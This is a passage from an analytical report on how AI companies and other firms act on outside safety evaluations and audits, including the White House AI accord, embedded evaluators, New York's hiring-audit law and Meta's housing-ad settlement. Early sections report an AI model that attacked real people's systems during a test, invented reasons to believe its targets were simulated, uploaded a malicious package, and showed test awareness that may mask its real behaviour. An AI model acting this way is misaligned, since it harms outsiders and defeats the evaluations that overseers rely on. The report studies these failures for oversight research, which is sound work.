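Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file written for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the model continue the task, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model in the comparison. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks even when its reasoning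 was bad, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

The experiment makes it unlikely that the behaviour was an honest mistake. It is weaker evidence of what caused the behaviour, because it relies on the model's own reasoning and answers, which may not reflect the actual cause.

The recommendations were for researchers who could study the training and for evaluators, who should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. AISI did not ask Anthropic to make a specific change by a specific date, so the company had no definite request to accept or refuse.

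### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic first presented the incident as a problem of testing. In a statement reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company pointed out that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and said an in-depth analysis was under way.

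On 23 October Anthropic published its own assessment alongside AISI's. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that by then the company had accepted that the failures were not necessarily specific to cyber incidents and reflected wider issues with the model's conduct in evaluations. Anthropic had confirmed the fault with its own experiment rather than relying on AISI's findings. It replayed the task from one point in the original transcript, and Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of these runs, Kumari reports, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

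It argued that ordinary users were safer than the incident might suggest. The Indian Express also reports Anthropic's view that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That is reasonable for products that run with those safeguards. However, Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's incidents, its offline monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate. Both statements may be true, since they concern different incidents and perhaps different systems. AISI or METR could test Anthropic's claim by running the safeguards on the transcripts of the attack.

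Anthropic also cooperated with the investigation. A few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. AISI had publicly embarrassed the company in August, but the two were still sharing findings in October. At least in this case, a government tester published bad news without losing the developer's cooperation.

Anthropic's acknowledgement is first-level uptake, and its replays come close to the third level, a changed test. The evidence for a changed model is less direct. Kumari reports that Anthropic planned further training to address the model's willingness to proceed despite evidence of real-world consequences. But Anthropic announced this plan in September, in an analysis of its own incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic stated that the analysis did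 not cover the AISI incident. AISI's finding may have made the training more urgent, but Anthropic's own incidents had already given it a reason to do the training.

### Whether later models improved

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to measure how often models would attack outsiders. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, for runs in which it did not, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

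| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
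| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The rate fell from 60% of runs with Mythos 5 to one in 300 with Mythos 5.1, but AISI could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. METR had raised the problem of evaluation awareness with Anthropic a year earlier.

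The dates also make the cause uncertain. AISI published these results less than three months after the incident, so Anthropic may have made some of the relevant training changes before it knew what Mythos 5 had done.

An outsider therefore tested the later models, as the fifth level of uptake requires, but could not establish whether Anthropic had fixed the problem. Anthropic could help by giving AISI two versions of the same model, one with the new training and one without, provided both were equally likely to recognise that they were being tested. If the version with the new training attacked less, the training would probably be the reason.

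OpenAI's models became worse on this measure, but GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. OpenAI could fairly argue that the model might act differently on the real internet, although the attacks broke the task's limits even in a simulation.

### Why security flaws get fixed faster

OpenAI fixed two security flaws in a day. METR first asked Anthropic for better evidence on whether models recognise when they are being tested. Ten months later, Anthropic had only listed the problem as a limitation.

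How hard a problem is to fix explains much of the difference. Findings about arguments can also get a quick response when editing is enough, as when Anthropic took six days to revise a risk report after METR criticised it. The July incident exposed two faults. AISI could address one by changing its own systems to restrict internet access, but the other required Anthropic to change how a model reasons during long tasks, which is a research problem. Difficulty does not explain every response, since Anthropic redesigned its classifiers in 2025 when a patch would have been easier.

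A working demonstration makes a finding harder to dismiss. OpenAI's engineers had discounted the flaws in ChatGPT Agent until CAISI showed them an attack that worked. METR had no such demonstration when it criticised Anthropic's staff survey. It could show that the survey was badly designed, but that didn't prove that a model was dangerous. A demonstration can also persuade a company that it has a problem without showing it how to solve it. AISI repeatedly showed the fault in Mythos 5 and Anthropic reproduced it, yet nobody can confirm that later models are free of it.

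The prospect of another test probably helps too, because the testers may soon find a poor repair. AISI's repeated rounds with OpenAI and Anthropic fit this explanation. But METR also kept returning to Anthropic, and its difficult requests produced results much more slowly. One difference is that METR was mostly checking a document, which better wording can improve, while AISI was attacking a system. Criminals will also attack a weak safeguard, whatever the testers do, which gives a company a reason to fix it that doesn't apply to a badly worded survey.

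Software companies have long-established routines for receiving reports of security flaws, ranking them and assigning someone to fix them. In 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far such routines could work for AI safeguards. It is less obvious who should handle a finding that a risk report relies on weak evidence, and the people who receive it may have written the report.

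Of these four explanations, cost fits the cases best, because it also accounts for the quick corrections to risk reports and the slow progress on Mythos 5. But the comparison relies on a few cases, most of which the companies chose to publicise. Without revealing any attack, AISI and CAISI could improve the evidence by publishing each finding's general type, the date they reported it, and the date and result of their retest.

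## The September 2026 White House pledge and evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 six companies promised the US president that they would let outside auditors examine their safety controls, although no law required it. That summer, AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems. Elections were five weeks away, and most voters wanted stricter rules for AI.

### From the summer's incidents to the White House

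Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* recounts that, before the pledge, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic had found four cases of Claude models entering outsiders' systems, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident. All four of Anthropic's cases occurred in tests built by one outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Anthropic now requires such partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards. Outside testing had therefore already gone wrong in one way when the companies offered more of it as a remedy.

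METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and published its account in late August. Amodei (2026) linked to that account on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he explained why he now wanted AI companies to slow down. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

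Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The only step Anthropic could take alone was to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and it committed to this immediately. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

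Sam Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was less enthusiastic, arguing that a company should not release a product it lacks confidence in. Huang still signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI.

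Trump had earlier dismissed fears of AI disaster as a hoax. His officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, connects Trump's change of tone to the coming elections and cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails. The accord let the administration respond to public concern without a new law, which Trump still opposed.

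### What the accord says about acting on findings

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the main clauses. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team will check that the controls work and "that any issues are remediated".
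- "An independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and will "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

The accord therefore commits companies to repairs, which many audit schemes do not, and assigns the work to the internal team and the board committee. A board can order managers to delay a product, so an auditor who reports to one has a better chance of being heard than an evaluator who can only publish. But the clauses set no deadline and don't define an "issue". Nobody has to tell the auditor what the company did, and the auditor has no role in checking the repair. A committee could accept a rewritten document as remediation.

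The auditor also has a narrow task, which Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review. Under the accord, no one outside the company is asked to judge whether the controls are good enough.

The government did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The accord's nearest equivalent to an industry standards body is the signatories' promise to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Amodei had wanted companies to set standards voluntarily while legislation was pending, and thought embedded evaluators would make that process more reliable, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That seems partly right, since a company is more likely to keep an agreement if it knows its rivals' compliance will be checked. But the companies would write the standards themselves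 and choose who checks compliance.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. A signatory that falsely told investors it had an independent auditor could still face a claim for deception, but one that hired an auditor and ignored the report would be harder to pursue.

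The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on some, which the White House published in a statement quoted by CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditor has no deadline for finishing.

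On this timetable, the auditor arrives up to a month before the standards are ready. That could help if the auditor gets to criticise the drafts. Otherwise the company will write its own standards and pay someone to confirm that it meets them. The word "hire" also suggests that the company will choose and pay the auditor, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. METR accepts no money from AI companies, so it could not be hired in the ordinary sense.

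### Four arrangements, compared

The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI had offered outside evaluators by mid-October.

| Evaluator | Access | Payment | Right to publish | Company's duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Promised as comparable to an employee's; more limited than METR's in October | Anthropic pays directly | More limited than METR's | None announced |
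| METR, at Anthropic | Six people with office space, company hardware and most internal systems | METR uses its own funds | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | None announced |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report | Not announced | Anthropic must approve | None announced |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Employee-like access promised, no detailed plan yet | Not announced for embedded work | OpenAI redacts confidential information but says it does not seek approval of the full text | None announced |

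Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture first, on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. It includes attacking the models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic's promise that evaluators could watch models "take shape in training" and speak directly to employees, though the two companies were still working out the details.

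The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $400 million a year combined. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even the most demanding audits of a frontier developer would cost several million dollars a year, about 1% of that annual sum. The investment is meant to expand capacity well beyond audits of Anthropic, and Accenture plans to work for other developers too. Even so, its size makes it hard to argue that thorough outside checks are unaffordable.

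METR's team started with much broader access. Under the agreement Anthropic announced on 15 October, the team's six members can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The agreement excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague, and that it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a risk question really depends on them.

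SecureBio has the lowest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. It published a pilot review of the previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Afterwards, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. A company can reasonably want to see how a new partner handles dangerous information, but making SecureBio's future rights depend on this review also gives it a reason to be gentle.

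OpenAI had made promises similar to Anthropic's but had not presented its own plan for embedded evaluators by mid-October, Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

All four arrangements are weakest in the final column of the table. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. These sensible measures would help bring findings out, but none would oblige a developer to reply to a finding or repair the fault.

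### The dispute over publication

In September, Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". But Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October, two people told Reuters, whose report ran in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, one of the two thought Anthropic's position had begun to shift. A week later, Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings.

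Anthropic disputed part of this account, saying that evaluators it had worked with before already controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, and that it reserved approval rights only for new firms. OpenAI said that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR's situation still changed, because Anthropic had kept a veto over METR's earlier written reviews.

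The sequence of events suggests that a public promise can give an evaluator bargaining power it otherwise lacks. If METR had walked away, Anthropic would have had to explain why its chief executive's main proposal had failed within weeks. Press coverage probably mattered less to the first shift, which came before the Reuters story, although Anthropic may have known that reporters were asking questions.

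Embedding evaluators poses a risk to the companies, because an evaluator who has seen how one developer trains its models could take the method to a competitor. One proposed safeguard would bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A second would have company employees observe the evaluators at work.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes less intrusive precautions. New staff practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock conversations, and only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see the embedded team's material. This probably protects secrets well, but it makes it harder for METR to notice that two developers share a weakness. Observers from the company would hinder evaluations more, because an employee is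 unlikely to report a problem to an evaluator while a colleague listens.

### AEF-1 and SecureBio's four days

Evaluation organisations have tried to strengthen their position by agreeing on AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' working conditions. AEF-1 states that a proper evaluation often requires at least 20 business days.

SecureBio disclosed how far its work on OpenAI's Astra model fell short of the standard of 20 business days. It had agreed with OpenAI on five business days before the release, a quarter of the standard, and received four. The agreement itself accounts for 15 of the 16 missing days. The remaining day attracts attention because OpenAI had agreed to provide it.

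AEF-1 does not treat 20 days as necessary in every case. A team that already has its questions and scoring ready could repeat a familiar test in four days and learn something useful. It would have much more trouble investigating a surprising result or developing a new attack, which is when a tester is most likely to find something the company has missed.

Unless someone can enforce it, a standard like this leads mainly to disclosure. SecureBio accepted the short period and disclosed it, so readers can give a reassuring result less weight. It could have refused, but OpenAI could then have released the model without SecureBio's test. Evaluators would have more influence if they all declined to work below the minimum, because a developer can replace one group more easily than the whole field. A regulator or a large customer could also make the standard a condition of approval or purchase.

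Embedding evaluators is another way to avoid the problem. An evaluator who follows a model through training can report a fault while engineers can still change the training, instead of waiting for a finished version a few days before launch. This may be the biggest practical advantage of embedding when a finding requires a new model and not just a filter.

### Independence and the size of the teams

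On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the letter set three minimum conditions. An evaluator should not be owned or governed by a frontier company, should have no other significant business with one, and should accept no payment that depends on its findings.

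Accenture has trouble meeting the condition about other business. It earns money by helping companies and governments adopt AI, and it has a commercial partnership with Anthropic for that purpose, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic replies that this adoption work helps Accenture understand how organisations use AI in practice. It also said that it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Neither answer removes the conflict, because Accenture would still recommend Claude to customers even if pooled funding paid for the evaluation.

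David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR, whose donors include individuals, foundations and public bodies, replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That rule is stricter than the open letter requires, and it is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic pays for METR's opinions. But it does not cover friendships, shared professional circles or donations from people who have invested in Anthropic, any of which could make a reviewer more trusting.

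The suspicions about METR also conflict. People who distrust evaluators because of effective altruism expect them to exaggerate danger, while people concerned about ties to Anthropic expect them to understate it. METR's record gives some support to both worries but proves neither. It has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in every review, but has often criticised the evidence for it. Publishing the relevant personal ties with each report would let readers judge for themselves.

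Some security specialists doubt that six people can do the job. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects such a team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He thinks the comparison with banking is unfavorable to Anthropic because large banks have teams of resident examiners. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Both can be right, since a small team with wide access can find serious faults even if it cannot vouch for what it did not read. AI tools could let it read more. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents, it had Claude examine those that looked relevant. An evaluator who did the same would be relying on the product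 under examination.

Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to correct a problem. METR's team at Anthropic also works inside the company, but it has no regulator behind it, which weakens the comparison with banks more than the difference in staff numbers does.

### What had changed by December

Evaluators' access to AI companies had clearly improved. In the summer of 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss from a draft paper and a one-hour question session. In the autumn of 2026, it had six people inside Anthropic with the right to publish their views. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) confirmed that the embedded work had begun and proposed legislation to make auditing and embedded evaluators compulsory for frontier developers.

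The first published results of closer access are harder to identify. METR's review of 5 November appeared three weeks after Anthropic announced the embedded team, so METR had probably done much of the work under earlier terms. The review is still a good example of what more access can bring, because METR challenged Anthropic's judgement about its early-warning threshold, whereas the spring reviews had mostly criticised the evidence.

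As of early December, no company appears to have publicly credited an embedded evaluator with prompting a change to a model or safeguard. Anthropic did tighten its requirements for testing partners, but because of its own incidents. It found the fourth in August while preparing material for METR, before either the essay or the accord. Two months is a short time to find a fault, fix it and write about it, so the lack of reported changes is weak evidence of what the arrangement will eventually achieve.

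It is also unclear how much of the new access is due to the White House. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before they signed, and companies were already taking some of the accord's other steps, according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Amodei attributes his proposal to the incidents and the speed of progress. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had warned investors about legal claims over autonomous AI, while OpenAI faced a class action over the Hugging Face attack. Either company might have wanted independent evaluators for those reasons alone.

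Competition probably spread the idea between companies. Amodei argues that when recruits say they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, rival employers become interested in it, and that customers and the press can have the same effect. OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic is consistent with this. However, thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates cite such practices because they think it will help them get hired, and believes the standard Anthropic is pulling others toward is still far too low.

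Any effect of the accord should be easier to see at Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which had made less prominent promises beforehand. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If these four signatories hire auditors by the deadline and Microsoft and Amazon do not, that will be some evidence that the accord caused the difference, though companies that were already willing to hire auditors were also more likely to sign. Showing an effect on safety would also require the auditors' reports to reach the board committees, and someone outside the companies to learn what the committees made them fix.

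## Audits ordered by law or court: New York, Meta and the European Union

The White House accord is voluntary, but since 2023 governments have required audits of hiring software, housing advertisements and large online platforms. These audits test for bias and harm to users instead of dangerous capabilities, but they have run long enough to show what companies do after a bad result. New York City requires employers to publish the result, a US court required Meta to meet numerical targets, and the European Union requires platforms to answer each recommendation in writing.

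### New York: publish the result

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of its first months, describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers software that helps decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that the tool will assess them.

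The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate gives the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 80 of the men (40%) and 45 of the women (30%). The impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The tool would have to pass three more women to reach 0.8.

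Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, keep using the tool and still comply fully. Employers can be fined $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for failing to audit the tool, publish the results or give the required notice.

The law also puts the duty on employers, who often can't fix the tools themselves. Most lease them from vendors, and usually neither the employer nor its auditor can see the training data or the inner workings of the model. An employer that dislikes its audit result can complain to the vendor or stop using the tool.

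In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, drawn mostly from those that hire Cornell University graduates. Including two documents that employers supplied later, the researchers obtained audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The other 95% may not have broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two employers could lease identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and outsiders had no way to check. The researchers call this situation, in which a missing audit may be either a violation or lawful, "null compliance".

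One employer told the researchers that it complied by not using such tools for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere. That affects New York applicants but leaves the software unchanged for everyone else.

The audits that employers published look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas and later took it down without giving a reason.

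Hiding a bad audit can make financial sense for an employer. The study puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for a single violation, and the employer was unlikely to be caught. Publishing a ratio of 0.75 could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more than the fine.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department that enforces the law had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The department mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. According to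 Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer, and the department had not followed up to see whether employers fixed anything.

All 32 employers had posted an audit. The Comptroller's comparison therefore shows sloppy checking of the employers that were easiest to check, but provides little evidence about those that posted nothing.

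The department's response is a small example of a regulator accepting audit findings. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions, staff training, better records and closer reviews of audits. It declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a way of finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the violations the Comptroller had identified. It said that its resources were limited, which is reasonable, and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because a department that waits for complaints through a broken hotline won't see much evidence either way.

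New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Meta: build a system and hit the targets

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over housing advertisements on Facebook and settled within a week. Advertisers choose who may see an ad, and Meta's software then selects which of those people see it. Journalists and researchers had shown that this selection could favour one race or sex even when the advertiser had not.

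Meta had already settled a similar dispute with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, in 2019. Outside researchers later tested two of Meta's audience-selection tools and found that bias persisted despite the settlement's measures. The 2022 agreement went further by requiring Meta to stop using one of the tools for housing ads and build a new system to correct disparities in delivery, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. That sum is too small to have driven the decision to rebuild part of an advertising system, so the pressure must have come from the lawsuit and the court.

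Meta's answer is the Variance Reduction System, which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. When Facebook has space for an ad, eligible ads compete in an automatic auction. Meta's software multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will click or take some other desired action, then adds a score for the ad's quality. If this estimate is higher for women, women will see the ad more often. The new system periodically compares the ad's audience so far with the audience it could have had, and raises or lowers the bid for particular users to bring the two closer.

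The gap between them is the "variance":

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

A group's delivered share is its share of the ad's impressions, meaning the times the ad appeared on someone's screen. Its eligible share is its share of the impressions of all ads shown to the targeted users over the previous 30 days. Suppose women have an eligible share of 50% but receive 62% of the impressions of an ad for a flat. The variance is ½ × (0.12 + 0.12), or 12%, because Meta would have to move 12% of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible shares. Meta estimates each user's race from surname and postal area.

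The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court in January 2023 that it had agreed on targets with Meta. Among housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions, 82.6% had to have a variance by sex of 10% or less by April 2023, rising to 91.7% by December. For race, the target rose from 72.2% to 81.0%. The agreement also set targets for a stricter 5% limit and for ads with at least 300 impressions. If the two sides had not agreed on targets, the settlement would have expired within months of being signed, and the government could presumably have gone back to suing.

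The consultancy Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance every four months. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, and the Justice Department approved it. The table shows the results for race among ads with at least 300 impressions, taken from Guidehouse's first and third reports and its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Targets in force | Variance of 10% or less: target | Result | Variance of 5% or less: target | Result |
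|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 69.7% | 75.6% | 48.5% | 52.1% |
| December 2023 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| December 2023 targets, applied to May–August 2024 | 80.1% | 83.8% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met these targets each time, though the Guidehouse report for late 2023 shows that it barely met the 10% one. Its results kept improving in 2024 after the targets had stopped rising, perhaps because Meta wanted a safety margin or because the system was getting better.

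Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse got them by repeating Meta's calculation on totals that Meta supplied for each ad. It also created artificial data to test the steps before those totals, and found several quirks, such as samples of users smaller than Meta's software had requested. None was large enough to turn a pass into a fail. Guidehouse ran no ads of its own, so it would have had trouble noticing if Meta had miscounted who saw which ads.

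Imana and colleagues tested the system by running the same ad twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. The ads were actually for other things, such as golf and a hair product, so leaving off the label broke no rule. They ran 36 pairs, at $20 an ad for 24 hours. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

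Their baseline makes the system look somewhat more effective than it was. They didn't know Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the corrected ads, which those ads will naturally be close to. But the raw figures changed too. The share of the hair product's audience that was Black fell from 60–65% without the system to 43–44% with it. Meta had changed a safeguard, and outsiders had confirmed without Meta's help that the change had an effect, which is the fifth level of uptake.

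### What Meta's targets leave out

The same researchers found that Meta could hit its targets without giving more people a chance to see a housing ad. The variance is based on impressions rather than the number of people who see the ad. If men and women have equal eligible shares, an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero.

The targets also count every ad equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. They allow 19% of the larger ads to exceed the 10% limit for race. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect from 32,867 political ads on Meta's platforms, assuming that housing ads vary in size in much the same way. If the exempt 19% were the biggest ads, they would account for 79% of all impressions. There is no sign that Meta chose the exempt ads this way, but the researchers would like the reviewer to check.

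The targets also allow "levelling down", where the gap closes because the better-served group loses and nobody gains. Across the 36 pairs, switching the system on cut the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12.0%. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups saw the ad less. The researchers also tried splitting the advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did. So the loss of reach came from Meta's design and wasn't necessary for fairness.

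A company that must meet a numerical target will look for a convenient way to do so, and in this case the convenient way passed the cost on to advertisers. The reviewer received no information on costs, and so could not have raised the problem.

### Housing ads compared with job and credit ads

Meta later voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit. The same company therefore used the same system with a court-enforced target in one area and without one in the others, which is close to the comparison that research on safety findings usually lacks.

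Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad again, labelled as a credit ad and as a job ad. Black users made up 55–60% of the audience under these labels, compared with 43–44% under the housing label and 60–65% with no label. The researchers estimated that the variance was within the settlement's 10% limit for the housing version but above it for the credit and job versions, which performed much as if the system were off.

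This is the best evidence in the three regimes that the demand itself mattered. Meta was already correcting delivery for housing ads, so a lack of skill can't explain the difference. However, the test was small, covering one advertisement and three audiences. Meta may also have had technical or legal reasons to be more lenient with job and credit ads, and it had never published targets for them. Still, the voluntary extension did not give those ads equal treatment.

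### After the court's oversight ended

The settlement ran until 27 June 2026, and it is unclear what happened then. The Justice Department last updated its page on the case in January 2025. The last Guidehouse report listed there covers the period to August 2024, so the published results cover about 20 of the 42 months the system was to operate under the settlement. There appears to have been no public announcement of an extension, a final assessment, or a decision by Meta to keep or drop the system.

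The silence is a weakness of the arrangement, whatever Meta decided. If Meta met the housing targets because of the court's order, the job and credit ads suggest what might happen once the order lapses. Anyone with an advertiser's account and a few hundred dollars could find out by repeating the paired test.

Meta has since agreed to a tougher version of the same design. In August 2026 it settled claims by US states that its platforms harmed children, for up to $17 billion according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Agrees To $17B Settlement In Social Media Addiction Trial*. An independent auditor will have access to company information and can report concerns directly to the states' attorneys general. Biometric Update's *Meta agrees to enhanced age assurance in $18B settlement* adds that Meta and the states will appoint the auditor jointly. The agreement also sets error limits for commercial age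 checks, such as a false-positive rate of no more than 3% for users aged 13 to 15. The agreement still needed a judge's approval when the parties announced it. The auditor would depend less on Meta than Guidehouse did and could look beyond the totals Meta supplies.

### The European Union: accept or explain

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires them to have a yearly audit, and sets out what follows:

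1. The company hires an independent auditor, who checks its compliance with each duty and gives an opinion: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".
2. If the opinion is anything but positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timeframe.
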